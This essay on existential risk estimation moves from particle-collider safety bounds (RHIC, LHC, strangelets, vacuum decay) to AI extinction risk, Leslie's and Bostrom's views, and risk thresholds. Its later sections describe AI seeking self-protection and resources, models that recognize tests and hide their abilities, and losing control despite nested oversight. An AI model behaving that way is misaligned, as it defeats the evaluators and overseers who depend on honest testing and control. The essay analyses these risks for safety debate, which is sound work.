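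Kent says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right, so he is not predicting 120 or 60,000 deaths. He argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But expected deaths are a standard way to compare a small chance of a large disaster with a larger chance of a small one, and it's hard to see why the method should fail when the disaster is very large.

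Kent derived a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which allows at most about a one-in-a-million risk per year of an event that would kill around five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then made a rough allowance for future generations by assuming ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, for a billion years. That comes to 10¹⁷ lives and tightens the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent acknowledges that this step, which gives future people the kind of weight Leslie gives them, is controversial. The RHIC bound for vacuum decay meets even this limit, while none of the strangelet bounds in the table meets the looser one. Jaffe and colleagues also calculate a much tighter strangelet bound from supernova rates, about 10⁻²¹ over ten years, which meets the looser limit. But it assumes that iron nuclei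 at lower energies make strangelets about as readily as gold nuclei do at RHIC, and that the strangelets don't decay in space.

Some people involved in RHIC and CERN policy suggested comparing an artificial risk with the natural risk from large asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger is a poor reason to add an avoidable one. He has more sympathy for weighing the risk against the benefits of physics, which might include discoveries that save many lives, and he admits that his limits could then be too strict. Such an argument could justify taking a risk, but it could not show that the risk was negligible, which is what the public had heard.

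The reviewers' first version, in 1999, had described risk bounds of about 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how they had made this mistake. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the Moon's survival seems overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving anyway, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size.

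After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed these reassurances and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wrote that they had changed their position "considerably". He understood that the US government had authorized the experiments based partly on the original version of the review. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

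The revised review relies on theory. For a collision to cause a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, long-lived even in tiny lumps called strangelets, negatively charged, and possible to make in a collision far too hot for such lumps to form easily. To illustrate the last point, Jaffe and colleagues estimate how often collisions would produce a strangelet the size of a 20-particle nucleus. Measurements at lower energies suggest that each particle added to a clump makes it about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it perhaps five times rarer. Adding 18 particles to a nucleus of two, and 22 strange quarks, gives 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or about one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions.

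This is a strong argument, but nobody should treat 10⁻⁴⁶ as the real probability, because the chance of a mistake in the theory is surely much larger, though how much larger is a matter of judgment. Kent calls relying on theory possibly defensible, but points out that the reviewers originally made a different argument.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit on acceptable risk before the first atomic bomb test. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, he was quoted as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe, from the bomb igniting the atmosphere or the oceans, had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation in the Los Alamos report on the subject, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.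 With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent wanted people, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on acceptable limits beforehand, and others have since proposed similar limits for AI. Leslie called for enforcement but did not suggest a number, and Kent's paper does not cite him.

### Why our survival is biased evidence

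Hut and Rees had argued from the survival of our own region of space. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom point out that this argument is subject to an observation selection effect, because no observer could ever find that their own region had been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a region every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would all be in regions that had happened to survive so far.

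For strangelets, a simple remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we could have survived. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into strange matter in 4.6 billion years. This remedy doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would reach us as soon as we could see its effects.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date instead. If vacuum decay destroys any given region at a constant rate, once every τ years on average, the chance that the region survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, nearly all planets with observers must have formed early, before decay reached their region. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if τ were short. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of when habitable planets formed by the survival factor and concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more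 than 1.1 billion years. Like the doomsday argument, their argument relies on our position in time as evidence, but here that evidence makes the danger look smaller.

They then assumed that natural events would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, and got a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected to both steps. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, and a strangelet that arrived before the solar system existed would probably not have remained, so the rate of these disasters can't be inferred from a late formation date. Kent also noted that the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review support a factor of only ten, not a thousand, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

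His first objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would have destroyed the region whether or not the Earth had formed. Correcting for the bias also makes very little difference for vacuum decay. It replaces a limit of fewer than one natural disaster in the whole history of the universe with a limit of about one per billion years, which weakens the RHIC figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ by roughly a factor of ten. The limit of 10⁻¹² is much less secure for strangelets, since it still depends on how collisions would produce them.

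Tegmark and Bostrom thank Leslie for comments and cite *The End of the World*, but they cite it for dangers from human technology in general, such as nuclear war and engineered microbes, which their limit does not cover. For observation selection effects, they cite Carter and an earlier book by Bostrom.

### The Large Hadron Collider and later machines

The supernova argument was much weaker for CERN's new collider. Dar and colleagues calculated that its higher energy reduced their safety margin by a factor of about 53,000. Applying that factor to their RHIC figure bounds the risk at roughly one in a thousand over ten years, and they recommended further work. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (2003), by CERN's own study group of Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" from black holes or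 strangelets, as quoted in Physics World. Wagner was not persuaded, and in 2008 he and his colleague Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the collider from starting.

By 2008, CERN had evidence from RHIC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, note that the particles RHIC produced fit simple thermodynamic models, which severely limits how many strangelets the LHC could make. They also confirm that some cosmic rays hit the atmosphere with more energy than any LHC collision, and consider cosmic rays that hit the Sun, neutron stars and white dwarfs. The LHC therefore stays within the limit Leslie set in 2002.

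Physicists still don't know whether any machine could ever trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues wrote to 105 researchers and received 20 replies, mostly from people who had published on the subject. The average probability they gave that our vacuum is metastable was 45.6 percent, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven answered between 70 and 95 percent, because current particle physics predicts metastability. Seven answered 10 percent or less, mostly because they doubted that the theory holds at such high energies. The other six answered 50 percent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

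Stone and colleagues then asked how likely it is that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay, assuming the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, while five answered 90 percent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything physics allows. These counts are inconsistent with the reported average of 18.8 percent, because those five answers and two others of 10 and 50 percent would bring the average to at least 25.5 percent.

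Four of the respondents who answered zero argued that if decay could be induced, it would already have happened. This extends Hut and Rees's argument to every possible technology, even those that would arrange particles in ways that may never occur in nature. The results may also be biased toward low estimates. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results against current experiments, and Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear led some respondents to lower their estimates.

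## What did Leslie say about computers, and what did later arguments about AI take from him?

Leslie gives computers one paragraph in his essay *The end is nigh*. He thought the tiny self-copying machines of nanotechnology were probably two or three centuries away, and that full-sized computers posed "the main threat in the near future". He then lists five worries, and only the last resembles what people now mean by extinction from AI.

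Two of the dangers Leslie describes require no intelligence in the machine. Computers control nuclear weapons "to a degree kept secret from us", and they run information systems that might break down catastrophically. These are mostly new ways of setting off older disasters. A faulty warning system could start a nuclear war, but the war would cause the deaths, and it is hard to see how losing information systems alone could kill everyone.

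The others concern machines that surpass us. Leslie reports that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several suggested that it might then be good for computers to replace all of us, since computers could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working toward this. Leslie adds that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves", but he doesn't explain why. He was more interested in the people who wanted replacement. When he summarized the threats again in 1999, replacement was the only danger from computers that he kept.

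### Would the machines have lives worth living?

Leslie blamed the enthusiasm for replacing humans with computers partly on bad philosophy. He thought it "far from clear" that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious, and he held that only a conscious being can have a life worth living. He based the duty to keep the human race going on the value of happy lives, so to him a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would be worth no more than an empty one. Because replacement would be permanent, serious doubt about machine consciousness is enough to make it a terrible gamble, even without proof that machines can't be conscious.

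Leslie names no researchers, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, held roughly the view he describes. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040 and suggested that we might see them as "a worthy successor". He didn't want the robots to kill anyone. Humans would live on taxes from robot-run companies, in a "long, comfortable retirement", while superintelligent machines and people who had turned themselves into machines spread through space. But Moravec thought that humans who waited too long to leave Earth and convert might routinely be "eaten" by entities that wanted their matter and useful thoughts. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, a profile of Moravec for Wired, reports that he expected the robots to preserve humanity by simulating our civilization in great detail. Leslie would presumably have asked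 whether the simulated people felt anything.

Moravec had a different idea of consciousness. He describes a robot that simulates its next actions and changes its plan if the simulation turns out badly, and he calls this "a kind of consciousness". Leslie could accept this design and still doubt that the robot had any experiences. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* summarizes the usual reply, which is that the brain is a physical machine, so a computer could in principle duplicate its functions. On this view, if a computer behaved as people do, we would have the same evidence that it was conscious as we have for other people. The philosopher John Searle disagreed because he thought brains deal in meanings while computers only manipulate symbols, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*

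The appeal to equal evidence is weaker than it looks, because we infer that other people feel pain partly from the resemblance between their brains and ours. A machine trained on human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, so its talk would be much poorer evidence of them. Supporters of machine successors also dismissed people's revulsion as "species chauvinism". That charge doesn't fit Leslie, whose objection would largely disappear if the machines were conscious and happy.

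People still argue about Leslie's question of whether it would be good for intelligent machines to replace us. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, thinks the best thing for life on Earth would be for us to build such machines "and then usher in our own extinction". Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He reasoned that nobody can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. Even if he is right, these reasons show only that succession is likely, not that it would be good.

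Others object that nobody has asked the public for its consent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that AI companies could get consent from every individual, because giving each person a veto would block any large project. But in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers it unjust to transform all of society without clear democratic consent, even if the technology kills nobody. His objection applies more strongly to anyone who intends to replace humanity with AI.

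### What Bostrom took from Leslie, and what he added

The debate about nuclear extinction had faded when the Cold War ended (Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020), so Leslie's book came out at a quiet time for the subject. The best evidence of Leslie's later influence is in the work of Nick Bostrom, who was discussing the book on an email list by August 1998. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thanks Leslie for comments and calls *The End of the World* an "excellent book". Bostrom and Cirkovic thank him in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) for "stimulating our interest in extreme risk many years ago". Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) counts Leslie's book among "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk, the paper being Bostrom's own. He lists Leslie's 30 percent estimate there, but warns that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about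 them.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom cites Leslie for the world's supply of plutonium, past mass extinctions, the ethics of extinction and the doomsday argument, although he thinks it would be a mistake to apply that argument to our actual situation. He also refers readers to Leslie's first two chapters for more detail on some of the ways the world could end suddenly. But for the danger from superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human's, he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI* (2001).

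Bostrom imagines that we give a superintelligence the wrong goal by mistake. We tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its designers have made something useful only as a means, such as computing power, into the goal that overrides everything else. Leslie's remark that computers might themselves work toward replacing us didn't include a reason why they would. Bostrom's example supplies one that doesn't depend on the machine wanting to replace anyone.

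Leslie's essay contains no argument of this kind. The book may still have one, since the essay only summarizes it briefly, but the reviewers don't report one. On computers, Bracewell's list in Times Higher Education has only the entry "Disasters connected with computers", and Reilly, in *The Long View*, doesn't mention computers among the dangers. Moravec, who looked forward to machine successors, described an early form of the goal problem in a 1993 essay, three years before Leslie's book. He wanted to build laws into robot-run companies but thought the companies might "find creative interpretations of the laws", so people would need time to adjust them. He also warned that accident or malice could produce a rogue machine with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals", which he hoped the law-abiding machines would suppress.

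Bostrom also added the concept of existential risk, which he defined as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers futures in which humans survive, for example under a world government that stops technological progress forever. Machines built on Earth are also Earth-originating intelligent life, so if they replaced humans and flourished, Bostrom's definition might not classify human extinction as a disaster, whereas Leslie would.

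Leslie and Bostrom would probably agree about unconscious machines. In an appendix, Bostrom describes a future in which competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on unproductive pleasures. The activities that remain "may not even be associated with any consciousness", and he treats this as a possible existential disaster.

Leslie's and Bostrom's estimates are therefore hard to compare. Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 30 percent. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the risk of existential disaster below 25 percent. He gave no deadline then, but in 2009 he described this as a figure for the 21st century.

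### The case for AI extinction risk today

Häggström argues that a machine could be vastly better than humans at the thinking needed to seize control of the world, because evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of possible intelligence and thinking doesn't require a biological brain. He expects such a machine fairly soon, partly because the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time human experts need for them, has been growing exponentially. He also argues that unless we make sure the machine's goals match ours, it may develop very different ones and put them ahead of human welfare.

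The last part goes further than Bostrom's calculator. Häggström relies on the idea that almost any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, is compatible with any level of intelligence. He adds that nearly every final goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, so disaster doesn't require one particular blunder by the designers. He also points to experiments and real incidents in which AI systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts. A machine without a robot body could still act through the internet or persuade people to act for it.

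This argument doesn't depend on consciousness, because a machine that felt nothing could pursue its goals just as effectively. Leslie's doubts about machine consciousness therefore don't make extinction less likely, but if he was right, the result would be worse.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is more skeptical. It accepts that AI companies must eventually deal with the danger, but argues that they are "not very close" to building a system that could threaten us and that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. The judgment about timing has held up poorly, since by late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This also weakens the advice about priorities, which depended on the danger being distant.

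A better reply is that engineers may learn to give machines safe goals before anyone builds a superintelligence. Häggström shows why failing to do this could be fatal, but his three claims don't establish that we will fail.

### Do machines count in the doomsday argument?

Häggström's case doesn't use or need the doomsday argument. Someone who accepts Leslie's reasoning could add it, but the effect depends on whether machines count as observers. Reilly describes the long future in Leslie's argument as one in which humans, or "conscious entities" they devise, colonize space. In the 1998 email discussion, someone suggested that we might be halfway through the *organic* human race even if most future minds were uploads (minds copied from brains into computers). Bostrom (1998) replied, "But what's so relevant about being organic?" He also suggested counting periods of observers' lives instead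 of observers, so that the argument would still apply to a future with a few extremely long-lived minds.

The table starts from Leslie's initial 5 percent probability of human extinction and splits it equally between two kinds of extinction. It assumes 100 billion observers if conscious life on Earth ends soon and 100 trillion if humans or conscious machines fill the galaxy.

| Future | Initial probability | If only humans count | If conscious machines also count |
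|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and leave no conscious successors | 2.5% | 49% | 96% |
| Conscious machines replace humans and fill the galaxy | 2.5% | 49% | 0.1% |
| Humans fill the galaxy | 95% | 2% | 4% |

If machines count as observers, the argument almost rules out the future that Moravec welcomed. It makes the first future nearly certain, and that future includes the case Leslie feared, in which clever machines take over but none is conscious. These figures use the argument at full strength, which Leslie did not do, and anyone who treats their own existence as evidence can reject them. The probability changes from 49 percent to 0.1 percent depending on who counts as an observer, so it is a poor guide to the risk from AI.

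### Can anyone calculate the risk?

AI has no natural test like the one that cosmic rays provide for colliders. The nearest equivalent would be machines built by other civilizations. A superintelligence that rebuilt solar systems might be visible from far away, and Bostrom notes that we see no sign of anyone colonizing space. But we don't know whether any civilization ever got far enough to build a superintelligence, so the lack of visible colonization puts no limit on the risk from building one. Researchers also have no theory that predicts a machine's goals from its design well enough to calculate a bound on the risk.

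Häggström compares AI with the first atomic bomb test. The physicists who studied whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4 model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources. It added that "further research is needed", but released the model anyway.

AI companies mostly rely on testing each model. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of the four ratings became the overall rating and determined whether the company could release the model. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation that will arise after a model's release. A model that recognizes a test may also hide what it can do, a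 problem that doesn't arise when cosmic rays are used as evidence that colliders are safe.

People also disagree about how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI. He set his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, our chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below one half.

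Häggström judges the current risk to be at least 10 percent, though he doesn't give a limit of his own. Spread over a century, 10 percent would be about 0.1 percent a year, a trillion times Kent's looser limit for colliders. Unlike Leslie, Häggström now considers it roundabout and impractical to argue for action by appealing to future generations, since AI might kill everyone alive today within a few years.

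In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control, which he calls the Compton constant. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. The name is unfortunate, because there are doubts about whether Compton's own figure came from any calculation. The Guardian also misreports that figure as one in three million, when it was three in a million.

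*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped write, recommends estimating the chance that each promising method of control would succeed. One method is nested oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. Suppose it takes ten levels of supervision to get from humans to a superintelligence, and each level has an independent 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is only about 35 percent. If each level has a 99 percent chance, the overall chance rises to about 90 percent. The result depends heavily on each level's chance of working, which researchers can measure only with weaker systems than the ones they are worried about. Losing control would also not necessarily cause extinction, so even a reliable Compton constant would not give the chance of extinction.

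The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that superforecasters are more optimistic than AI experts. Despite such disagreement, Ord defends giving numbers and says he would "love to be pinned down", because others can then look for mistakes. That is a good reason for companies to publish their calculations, but a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding that the risk is low. In 2002, Bostrom saw the same problem with physics experiments and proposed a public watchdog with the authority to commission reviews before experiments went ahead.
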